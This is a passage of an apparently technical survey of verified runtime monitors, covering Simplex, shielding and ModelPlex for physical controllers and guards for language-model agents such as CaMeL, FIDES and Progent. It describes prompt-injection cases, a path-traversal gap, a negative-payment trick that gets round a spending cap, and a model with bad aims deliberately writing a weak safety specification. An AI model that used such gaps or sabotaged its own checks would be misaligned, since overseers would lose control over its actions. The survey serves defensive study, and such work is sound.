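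Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a lack of information from a lack of computing power. If a monitor cannot compute the right decision from the events it observes, a different mechanism might succeed with the same events, but if those events lack the information the rule depends on, no mechanism can enforce the rule until someone changes what it observes. If the agent's only capability is for a channel to the monitor, an engineer has to classify only the requests the monitor accepts on that channel, and can check whether carrying out each one also sends something.

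## Can a checked monitor keep a learned controller physically safe?

A monitor for a machine needs a safe command to replace any command it blocks, and it must send the replacement while there is still time for it to work. If a monitor blocks a file read, the file simply stays unread, but a car keeps moving after its monitor blocks a steering command.

### The Simplex design

In a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", Lui Sha described a design of this kind called Simplex. Simplex has an advanced controller that nobody can verify, a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects which one controls the machine. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, explains that the combined system has the safety of the fallback controller and the features of the advanced one.

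*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any. It then checks in one pass that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could take the fast program's place.

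With a machine, the switch often cannot determine whether a command is the right one, but it can check whether the fallback could still take over afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha's confidence in the secondary controller comes from more than 25 years of use, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

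### The recoverable set

Let S be the set of safe states, such as those in which a car touches no obstacle. A recoverable set R is a subset of S that the machine never leaves if it starts there with the fallback in control. The switch accepts a command only if every state the machine could pass through before the next check is in R. Otherwise it hands control to the fallback.

If the machine starts in R, it stays there, because between one check and the next, either the switch has accepted a command that cannot take the machine out of R, or the fallback is keeping it there. Like the proof for the two-state automaton, this argument holds however the advanced controller chooses its commands.

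The switch has to look ahead because a safety violation can become unavoidable before it happens. A car moving at 10 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 5 metres from a wall, it has not yet broken the rule "never hit anything", but no command can prevent the crash. That rule is a safety property, yet a monitor cannot enforce it by refusing the last step before the crash, because that step is the car's motion rather than a command.

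For a machine that has to stay balanced, engineers often build R from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases while a given controller is in charge, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If every state in which the quantity is at most c is safe, those states form a recoverable set. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that such functions are hard to find for systems with learned controllers. Simplex needs such a function only for the fallback controller.

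The switch can also do the calculation while the machine runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes switches that use real-time reachability, which analyses, within the available computing time, where the machine could go next.

### How early the brakes must act

Suppose a car approaches a wall at speed v. Its brakes slow it at rate b, its engine can accelerate it at up to A, and the monitor takes up to e seconds to react. Before leaving the learned controller in charge until the next check, the monitor has to allow for the worst case, in which the controller accelerates at A until then.

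In e seconds of full acceleration, the car covers ev + Ae²/2 and reaches speed v + Ae. Then the monitor brakes. A car that brakes from speed u takes u/b seconds to stop and moves at u/2 on average, so it covers u²/2b. The whole distance is

ev + Ae²/2 + (v + Ae)²/2b.

Expanding the square turns the last term into v²/2b + Aev/b + A²e²/2b. The second and third parts of this equal A/b times (ev + Ae²/2), so the distance needed is

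v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev).

For v = 10, b = 5 and A = 2, in metres and seconds, the first term is 10 metres. With e = 0.1, the second term is 1.4 × 1.01, and the total is 11.41 metres. With e = 0.5, the second term is 1.4 × 5.25, and the total is 17.35 metres.

An engineer who knows that the delay can reach half a second can use the larger distance, and the car will merely be more cautious. An unknown delay is dangerous. Suppose the monitor uses 11.41 metres, but another program sometimes holds it up for half a second. With the wall 11.5 metres away, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. The car covers 5.25 metres and reaches 11 metres per second before the brakes act. It then needs 12.1 metres to stop but has only 6.25, so it hits the wall at about 7.6 metres per second. The formula and the monitor's code were correct, but a lower layer did not provide the timing they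 depended on.

Safety depends on the longest delay rather than the average, because a single late reaction can cause an accident. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds of processor time. seL4's processor-time budgets can limit how long other programs delay such a loop, and the kernel can count the time a shared service uses against the budget of the program that requested it. The value of e must also include the time to read the sensors and the time before the brakes take hold.

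In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove collision avoidance for robots that turn and accelerate in two dimensions. Their models include reaction delays, sensor and brake errors, and moving obstacles. If an obstacle can approach at speed V, the robot needs extra room equal to V times the time it takes to stop, or V(e + (v + Ae)/b), where e is the reaction delay, v the robot's speed, A its maximum acceleration and b its braking deceleration. In the example with a delay of 0.1 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second adds 3.21 metres.

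No robot can prevent every collision with something that moves, since a vehicle could drive into it while it stands still. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove passive safety, meaning the robot is never moving when a collision happens. A robot could satisfy this by stopping right in front of a truck, so they also prove a stronger property, that the robot leaves others enough room to stop. The stronger property depends on knowing how hard the others can brake and how quickly they react. Because a monitor that never let the robot move would count as safe, they further prove that a robot obeying these rules can still reach its goal and cross an intersection.

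### Deriving the check from a proof

Someone who derives such a condition by hand can overlook a case. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives it automatically from a model of the machine that has already been proved safe.

The running example is a water tank that holds at most m litres. At each turn the controller chooses a flow f between −1 and 1 litres per second, and the level x then changes at that rate for at most ε seconds. In the model, the controller may choose any flow up to (m − x)/ε, and a theorem prover has shown that the level then always stays between 0 and m.

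The real controller may be any program, so ModelPlex needs a test of whether its choice is one that the model allows. Let α stand for one turn of the model, x for the state before it and x⁺ for the state after it. The exact condition is

⟨α⟩(x = x⁺),

which means that at least one run of α leads from the first state to the second. A monitor could not evaluate this quickly, because α contains free choices and a differential equation. The prover therefore replaces each free choice with its limits and, where the check covers the physics, each differential equation with its solution, until only arithmetic remains. It also proves that the resulting formula implies the original one.

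For the tank, the essential part of the result is −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε. If the tank holds 10 litres (m), contains 9.8 (x) and the controller's next turn may be half a second away (ε), the largest permitted inflow (f) is 0.4 litres per second. An inflow of 1 litre per second could raise the level to 10.3, so if a learned controller outputs that value, the monitor substitutes a flow that has been proved safe. A monitor that only checked whether the level was below 10 would detect the overflow only after it had happened.

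Mitsch and Platzer derived checks for several earlier models of vehicles and robots. The last column gives the time on a 2.4 GHz processor.

| Model | Steps in the safety proof | Operators in the derived check | Seconds to derive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 38 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Cruise control | 969 | 78 | 3.3 |
| Speed limit | 410 | 163 | 2.1 |
| Ground robot | 3,350 | 108 | 23.4 |

A check with 163 additions, comparisons and similar operations takes far less computation than even a small neural network. The difficult work is building the models and proving them safe beforehand.

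### When the physical model is wrong

These proofs are all about models, and no model matches a real machine exactly. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) warns that a safety proof applies to the machine only to the extent that the model is adequate. It describes ModelPlex as an improvement on earlier Simplex monitors, partly because ModelPlex also checks the model against the machine's actual behavior.

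It does this with two more monitors. The model monitor compares each new measurement with the model's prediction. If the tank's level rises faster than the chosen flow can explain, perhaps because a valve has stuck, the monitor switches to the fallback. By then the tank might already be too full, so the prediction monitor allows for some error in advance. If the real flow can differ from the chosen one by up to 0.1 litres per second, this monitor lowers the limit in the example from 0.4 to 0.3. Mitsch and Platzer derived a prediction monitor only for the water tank, and a person had to carry out 31 of the 135 steps.

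Someone still has to choose how much error to allow, and no guarantee is possible if the real machine can deviate from the model without limit. For example, if a wet road reduces b from 5 to 3, the car needs 18.35 metres to stop with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, which is more than it needed on a dry road with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. The model monitor would not help much, because weak brakes produce no unexpected measurement until the car uses them. A safe design therefore has to assume the worst road the car might meet, which means keeping the same long distance on dry roads.

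### Carrying the check to machine code

The derived formulas use exact numbers, while a processor stores numbers with limited precision. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closes this gap and the remaining ones with a series of linked proofs. ModelPlex produces the checks, and VeriPhy wraps them in a program that reads the sensors, gets a command from the untrusted controller, tests it and sends either that command or the fallback. VeriPhy then replaces each exact number with two whole numbers that the true value lies between. If these bounds leave it unclear whether a command is safe, the program uses the fallback. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the program into machine code.

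The final theorem states that the machine stays in a safe state as long as the program does not report that the model has failed. It does not cover cases where the program runs out of memory. The trusted base includes the arithmetic solver, a short parser, and the cores of two proof assistants, which have about 12,000 lines in total.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor. Its check is

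(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, V the top speed and v⁺ the speed the controller requests. There is no braking term, because the robot is slow enough to stop almost at once. With V = 25 centimetres per second and ε = 0.22 seconds, it may keep driving only if it is at least 5.5 centimetres from the obstacle.

The robot started 75 centimetres away and drove towards the obstacle at speeds from 10 to 25 centimetres per second. One controller behaved correctly, and the monitor never overruled it. The other jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 centimetres to spare. It also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. In simulation, the monitor detected hostile obstacles and large disturbances as violations of the model. After a violation, the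 theorem no longer applied, and stopping was only the best available response.

These trials show that the monitor can run on cheap hardware without constant false alarms. They tested the theorem only at walking pace or slower, and neither controller was learned.

### Sensors that are themselves learned

VeriPhy's theorem depends on sound sensor readings. This robot's laser readings were off by up to 3 centimetres, which a safety margin can cover. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to machines whose sensors do not reveal the exact state. But the laser also detected only about 94% of obstacles, and a safety margin cannot compensate for the ones it missed.

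The problem grows when a neural network estimates the distance from camera images. If the network fails to recognise a pedestrian, the monitor receives no report of an obstacle and, correctly for that input, allows the car to accelerate. The network is then part of the trusted base, which defeats much of the design's purpose.

Adding a second copy of the network does little good, since both copies are likely to make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) instead favours combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor, which share fewer ways of failing. It applies the Simplex idea to perception and has the learned part and the safety part work together. This approach works best for rules about simple quantities such as distance, which a laser or radar can measure without identifying the object, so no learned perception is needed. Learned perception is harder to avoid when the rule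 is to stop at red lights, because something has to recognise the light.

### Monitors on seL4 in aircraft

VeriPhy also assumes that the untrusted controller cannot change the monitor's memory. Sha calls this requirement "protection" and lists it among the things engineers must verify in any Simplex system. A kernel such as seL4 can provide this protection, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded several aircraft that rely on it.

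In DARPA's HACMS programme, engineers moved software on an unmanned Boeing helicopter, the Little Bird, onto seL4. Professional attackers who were given full control of a Linux guest on the aircraft's mission computer could not break out of it. A later programme, CASE, placed small filters and monitors between an aircraft's software components. The filters discarded malformed messages, and the monitors raised an alarm when a sequence of messages broke a rule. A tool generated this code from specifications, together with proofs that the code met them. The software behind the filters was conventional, including a hand-written route planner, so CASE did not test the containment of a learned controller.

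In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at DEF CON to try to steal a drone, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised its seL4-based system. As Anderson warned, failed attacks cannot prove a system secure, so the main evidence for isolation is still the kernel's proofs. The Little Bird trial is still relevant to learned controllers, because the kernel's guarantee is the same whether a person or a trained model controls the guest. But the attackers were trying to escape from their part of the system. The trials did not test whether the aircraft would fly safely if a contained controller sent well-formed but dangerous commands, which is the problem Simplex addresses.

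### Shielding a learner

Research on learned controllers often uses a related method called shielding. A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward, so without protection it may learn that an action is dangerous by taking it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor, called a shield, that sits between the learner and its environment both during training and afterwards. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the learner's chosen action only if it is unsafe.

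To find the safe actions, a program solves a game in advance. In each round the environment moves and then the controller moves, and the controller loses if it ever reaches a forbidden state. The program starts with the set of all states that are not forbidden and removes those from which the environment can force the controller out of the set. Once these are gone, the environment may be able to force the controller out from other states too, so the program repeats the step until no more can be removed. The remaining states form a recoverable set, and the shield permits exactly the actions that keep the controller within it.

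For example, suppose a car drives along a row of squares toward a cliff. Its state (d, v) gives its distance from the cliff in squares and its speed, which is at most 3. In each turn the controller changes the speed by at most 1, and the car moves forward by the new speed. It must never reach d = 0. The first round removes (2, 3) and (1, 2), because the car goes over the cliff from either state even if it brakes. The second round removes (3, 3), since braking leads to (1, 2) and anything else leads over the cliff. The state (4, 3) remains, because the car can brake to (2, 2), then to (1, 1), and then stop. So a learner at (5, 2) may brake or hold its speed, but the shield forbids it to accelerate, which would lead to (2, 3).

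Solving the game produces the fallback that an engineer would have to design in Simplex. The guarantee holds from the start of training, however badly the learner behaves. Alshiekh and colleagues require only a coarse model of the environment, but the model must allow for everything the real environment can do. If the real car sometimes slid an extra square, (4, 3) would no longer be safe.

The reward alone would not give this protection. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) uses neural networks, each trained for two million steps, to steer around randomly placed obstacles. The networks gain 10 points for reaching the goal and lose 10 for a collision, so a network that collided occasionally could still score well. The paper addresses the further problem that a shield may become invalid when the machine it was designed for changes.

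Some environments offer no perfectly safe action. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one task is to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. The shield uses the lowest probability of ever reaching the lava and restricts actions according to a threshold, which limits the risk of an accident but doesn't eliminate it. In another task, a second player tries to catch the learner, and the shield assumes that this player always makes the best move. The software builds its model of the environment automatically from the simulation, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect it. This requires a simulator whose rules are known exactly, and no such simulator exists for a real road.

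### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

Blocking an unsafe command is sometimes enough to keep a system safe. Sha describes an infusion pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, but the pump can block a dose that is too large, and withholding morphine cannot cause an overdose. A car can usually brake, although stopping in a fast lane creates a new danger. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

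Aviation has verified or well-tested programs for parts of this task. *GURU* (2026), a design for engineering and operating critical systems with learned agents, uses such programs as fallbacks, for example an algorithm that detects and avoids other aircraft. A set of rules specifies when a fallback must take over from the learned agents. *GURU* also notes that current aviation guidance calls for independent verification of learned components throughout their development, so a manufacturer that uses a monitor is still expected to examine the component itself.

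A fallback can also be safe but too limited to be useful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) tested a shield on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns points for staying upright and for moving forward. The backup controller could only hold the robot near one balanced posture. It could recover from so few states that the shield always classified hopping as too risky and intervened at every step. The robot never fell and earned all 1,000 points for staying upright, but the learned controller never had control.

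The paper suggests that such robots may need backup controllers, perhaps learned ones, that can recover from more situations. A learned backup would bring back the original problem of verifying a neural network. But this network could be much smaller than the main controller, so existing tools might be able to verify it.

Another option is to train a network, called a neural certificate, to identify the recoverable set. The certificate is useful only if it is correct. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes checking it while the machine runs instead of proving it correct for every state beforehand. This reduces the work, but the machine starts running without a complete proof. If a check then fails, the machine still needs a safe action, and the certificate can no longer be relied on to identify one.

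## Can the software around a language-model agent be proved to block forbidden actions?

A monitor for a language-model agent can usually refuse an action without needing a fallback controller. The harder problem is the range of things an agent may request. Moon and Varshney limit this range by considering agents that act only by choosing from a fixed list of typed actions. The type defines the form an action can take, such as *read* with a file path, *call* with the name of a tool, or *stop*. The agentic framework, which is the program that receives these actions and carries them out, is ordinary code, so people can prove properties of it.

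### A model that may do anything

Moon and Varshney describe the framework in Dafny and represent the model as a method with no body. The method's declaration specifies only that it returns a value of type *Action*, so Dafny accepts a proof about the framework only if it holds for every such value. Verification researchers call this havoc semantics. A real model chooses its actions based on the conversation, but the proof covers every sequence it could choose.

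The framework responds to each action with a boundary event, such as a file read, or with an event that has no effect if it refuses the action. The rule set is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true if, in state s, action a may cause event e and leave the system in state s′.

The proof is a forward simulation, as in the kernel proofs. The abstract machine M is a short specification of safe behaviour, and the concrete machine I models how the framework operates. In this proof, each step of I must have a matching step of M that responds to the same action with a related event. If M's step satisfies M's rules, Π_M, I's step must also satisfy the framework's rules, Π_I.

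The theorem is that if every step of M satisfies Π_M for every sequence of actions, and I refines M in this sense, then every step of I satisfies Π_I, whatever chooses the actions.

The proof uses the simulation to match any run of the framework to a run of M with the same actions. Each step of M's run satisfies Π_M by the first assumption, so the matching step of the framework satisfies Π_I.

Dafny checks both assumptions for a particular framework. A corollary extends the result to the deployed system, but it also assumes that every external effect corresponds to an event in the model, which Dafny cannot check. Moon and Varshney call this assumption "effect exclusivity", and it is the equivalent of complete mediation for agents.

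### A spending cap

Suppose an agent may spend at most 500 euros in total. Its only action is *pay(a)*, where a is a whole number of euros. The monitor keeps a running total t, because checking only that each payment is at most 500 would let the agent pay 500 twice. It accepts a payment if t + a ≤ 500, sends it to the bank and adds a to t.

This version works for ordinary amounts, but the type also allows negative ones. Suppose the bank ignores a negative payment. The agent can then choose this sequence:

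| Action | Check | Recorded total t afterwards | Money actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pay(400)* | 0 + 400 ≤ 500, accepted | 400 | 400 |
| *pay(−400)* | 400 − 400 ≤ 500, accepted | 0 | 400 |
| *pay(500)* | 0 + 500 ≤ 500, accepted | 500 | 900 |

The specification has its own number m, the money that has left the account, and requires m ≤ 500. The two machines are related when t = m. A proof of the refinement has to show that t and m are still equal after every possible action. They are not equal after *pay(−400)*, so the proof fails, whereas testing would reveal the problem only if someone thought to try a negative payment.

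The repaired monitor accepts a payment only if a > 0 and t + a ≤ 500. If it refuses, neither t nor m changes. If it accepts, both rise by a, so they stay equal and m is at most 500. Since both start at 0, the cap holds after any sequence of actions.

The developer could instead have declared that amounts are never negative. But then the parser that turns the model's text into actions would have to reject "−400", and in Moon and Varshney's design the parser is an unproved part of the trusted base. The proof also depends on an accurate description of the bank. If the bank charged 2 euros for each transfer, the account could lose more than 500 euros even though the monitor worked as specified.

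### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, a very small framework in which developers describe an agent as a graph. Each node does some work and returns an action, which determines the next node. For an interface with four kinds of action, they proved that the agent reads only files in its workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list and never exceeds a maximum number of steps.

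The first of these results is weaker than it sounds because the published theorem counts a path as being in the workspace if its text begins with the workspace's path. If the workspace is "reports", the earlier example "reports/../passwords" passes this test. The agent could then read the password file without contradicting the theorem, unless other code resolves the ".." first.

Dafny translates the verified code into Python, and nobody has proved the translation correct. Moon and Varshney tested the Python program with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. Their model of the framework also leaves out timing, side channels and concurrency.

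### Specifications written by language models

Language models wrote PocketFlow's specification, the model of its code and the proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the formal work. Dafny rejects invalid proofs, so the main danger is a bad specification. A language model that can see the code may write a specification that only describes what the code does, as Spoq does. Moon and Varshney therefore had the language model write the safety rules from the interface and a template of typical rules, without access to the code.

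The result then had to pass three tests before the final verification:

- Dafny must be able to parse and type-check the specification within 30 seconds.
- Verification must fail when the pipeline removes almost all of the proof's content. If it still succeeds, the specification requires nothing.
- Verification must fail when a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof.

If a test fails, the model may change only the proof file and try again.

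Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two agents, with and without access to the code when writing the rules. All the proofs succeeded. Each path through an agent's graph took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

One agent answered questions by looking up documents on an approved list, but the template had rules only for files and tools. Without access to the code, the model treated documents as tools and proved that the agent used only approved documents. With access, it classified documents separately from tools and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule "every tool call is approved" was true only because there were no tool calls, and no rule covered the documents. This specification passed all three tests. Moon and Varshney conclude that a further test is needed to check that each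 rule applies to something that can happen.

### Rule languages

Proving a framework correct for every new application would take a lot of work. Other designs provide a small language for rules and a fixed monitor program that enforces them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, in which a rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "send a Slack message only to alice". The monitor refuses any call that no rule allows.

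A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that rules P allow. A change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if an SMT solver confirms that A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any other change needs approval, so a planted instruction cannot expand the agent's permissions unnoticed.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every requested change in these tests, so the result measures how well the language model wrote the rules. It does not test the guarantee, which depends on someone refusing bad requests.

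Progent's conditions refer only to the current call, so they cannot express the spending cap. A limit of 500 euros per payment would allow any number of payments. The language model could propose a lower limit after each one, but nothing would force it to. Sistla and colleagues note more generally that rules without memory miss data flows that span several steps. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a similar language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm a transaction above some threshold. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people easily make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand.

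*LEANGUARD* (2026) adds a proof about the monitor, the program that applies the rules. Its rules have a precise meaning in temporal logic, which can express the order of events. The proof, written in another proof assistant called Lean, shows that the monitor's decisions always agree with that meaning. On τ²-bench, a benchmark, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the monitor and none with it, and their success at the tasks did not change significantly.

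### Separating the plan from untrusted data

A monitor can block a forbidden action, but planted text may still influence which permitted actions the agent chooses. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits this influence by using two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work together. The privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values to the program. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.

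Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps: read the channel, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the message. An instruction planted in the channel might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, but it cannot add a step that deletes files, because the privileged model never reads the instruction.

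To deal with the false address, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL's term for these records is "capabilities", but they are labels in the sense used here. Before each tool call, a Python rule checks the labels and could, for instance, block a message to an address taken from an untrusted source.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a design from Microsoft that lets the model choose one step at a time instead of planning everything in advance. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than that of the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass this variable to another tool without reading the data, so the label of the model's memory does not change.

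Sometimes the next step depends on the data. For example, a user may want a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the email and answer yes or no. An attacker who controls the email can still choose the answer, but a yes or no carries only one bit, which is too little to hold a new instruction. The rules can therefore treat it as less dangerous than free text. Costa and colleagues did not use these restricted answers in their experiments.

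### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with them on. When there were no attacks, the basic agent without the rules completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four groups, and FIDES with its rules on completed 50%. The basic agent with the same rules completed 42%, so FIDES recovered some of the loss by hiding data in variables. With FIDES, the stronger model o1 completed more tasks than GPT-4o did.

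Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable under these rules, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues also labeled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and someone deploying a real agent would have no list of the fields that attacks use.

Reported task completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a rate of 67% on AgentDojo. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks run without attacks. *Kairos* also reports a completion rate below half. These runs used different set-ups, and CaMeL's performance depends on how well the tools are documented, because the privileged model must write code to process each tool's output before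 seeing any of it.

Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL without data rules lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks for groups of agents, by an average of 21.6 percentage points over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The data rules reduce performance more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halved the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

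*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The token overhead was 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which calls the planner again with the full history at every step. Altered images and fake cookie banners could still mislead the agent, because they change the data that a fixed plan acts on.

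### Which parts have been proved

CaMeL comes with no proof that its labels prevent leaks, and Garby and colleagues show that they fail under some plans. Suppose a plan sets two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, to true. If the customer's secret balance is above some threshold, the plan sets *tmp* to false. Then, if *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. When the balance is high, *tmp* becomes false and CaMeL labels it secret, but the assignment to *rich* never runs. CaMeL updates labels only for code that runs, so *rich* remains true and its label remains public. CaMeL therefore allows the plan to send an email that reveals the high balance. Planted text cannot, however, make the privileged model write this plan.

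FIDES has been proved to satisfy explicit secrecy, which means that secret data does not flow directly into public outputs. The proof assumes that the model's answers are fixed by its inputs. An observer may still learn something about the secret data from which actions the agent takes. For example, the earlier agent that reveals a secret bit by uploading either red.txt or blue.txt would satisfy explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would essentially mean blocking all public outputs once the agent had used a secret.

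Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property for agents written in their own small programming language, LLMbda. If only the secret inputs change, the probability of each public result stays the same, except for what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes. The proof, written in Lean, covers the interpreter that calls the model and every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. They believe theirs is the first verified software of its kind. Moon and Varshney make a similar claim for PocketFlow, but their theorem is about permitted actions rather than the flow of information.

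An agent built in LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without its data rules. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the labels are tracked correctly but not that the rules forbid everything the benchmark counts as an attack.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole plan before it runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a finite-state machine, and a model checker searches every path through the machine for violations. It can check a rule such as "every ticket the agent opens is eventually closed", which a monitor that checks only the steps so far cannot enforce. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT assumes that loops may repeat any number of times, so it rejects some safe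 plans. An accepted plan contains the step that closes the ticket, but the ticket system might still fail to carry it out.

### Several agents together

The kernel proofs described earlier combine because each layer's theorem holds for every program above it, but CaMeL's protection does not combine in this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without data rules. One agent queried a database, one sent notifications and one coordinated the other two. A user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

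The first two plans were unaffected, because the database's contents stayed in variables. But the coordinator then placed the summary inside its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if users can ask for any combination of tools, every system with two or more such agents and a source of untrusted data has some request that exposes this weakness.

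Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a message that the receiving model may read and a set of variables that it may not. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks across five models succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks were against two older models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks adapted to it might have worked. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

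### Independent of alignment?

Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as independent of alignment, meaning that it holds whether or not the model shares its developers' aims. This is true of the theorem itself, because the proof covers every sequence of actions, including those of a hostile model or one far more capable than any today. CaMeL and FIDES protect the planning model from other people's text, but they rely on the model itself being trustworthy. If it wrote a harmful plan on its own, only the rules on individual tool calls could stop it.

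The assumptions behind the guarantee don't include anything about the model's aims either, but people may use a model to meet them. A language model wrote PocketFlow's rules, and in one run it left out the rule that mattered and still passed every test. A model with bad aims could do the same on purpose. A guarantee that doesn't depend on alignment therefore requires checking the specification without relying on the model that wrote it.

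The guarantee also covers only what the rules can express about actions. The 500-euro spending cap does not stop the agent from paying all 500 euros to a fraudster. A list of approved recipients would help prevent this, but no rule about typed actions can require the agent's messages to be true.

The theorem rules out more when the actions are narrower. A *pay* action that takes an amount has a limited effect that a developer can describe in advance. If the list includes an action that runs any shell command, the typed interface no longer limits what the agent can do. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their guarantee is then only as strong as whatever restricts that command.

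## What if the agent can run any program it likes?

Agents that write software usually work through a shell, a program that takes a line of text and runs the programs named in it. With a shell, an agent can install packages, run tests and search thousands of files. But the monitor receives only one type of action, *run*, with the line of text as its argument, so it needs some way to determine what that line would do.

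### One command with two effects

Sistla and colleagues use a small example to show why the text of a command is not enough. A company keeps its inventory in the file data/servers.csv. An agent may read the inventory for checks on its own machine, and it may upload a harmless status report, scratch/report.txt, to api.github.com, but the inventory must never go there. The agent proposes three commands:

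1. Upload scratch/report.txt to api.github.com.
2. Copy data/servers.csv to scratch/report.txt.
3. Upload scratch/report.txt to api.github.com.

The two upload commands have identical text. The monitor should allow the upload before the copy but refuse the one after it, because by then the report contains the inventory. A check based only on the text must allow both or refuse both.

A monitor that searches a log of past events for the origin of each uploaded file has to trace data that may have passed through several files. In Dogwood, Amazon's rule language for agents, the rules have to describe each chain of copies separately. If m kinds of action can copy data, there are mʲ possible chains of j steps, so covering every chain of up to k steps takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. With three kinds of action and up to four steps, that is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120. A single broad rule, such as "upload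 nothing written after the agent read the inventory", would also block a status file copied from a public template. Labels avoid both problems because each copy inherits its source's label, so one rule covers chains of any length.

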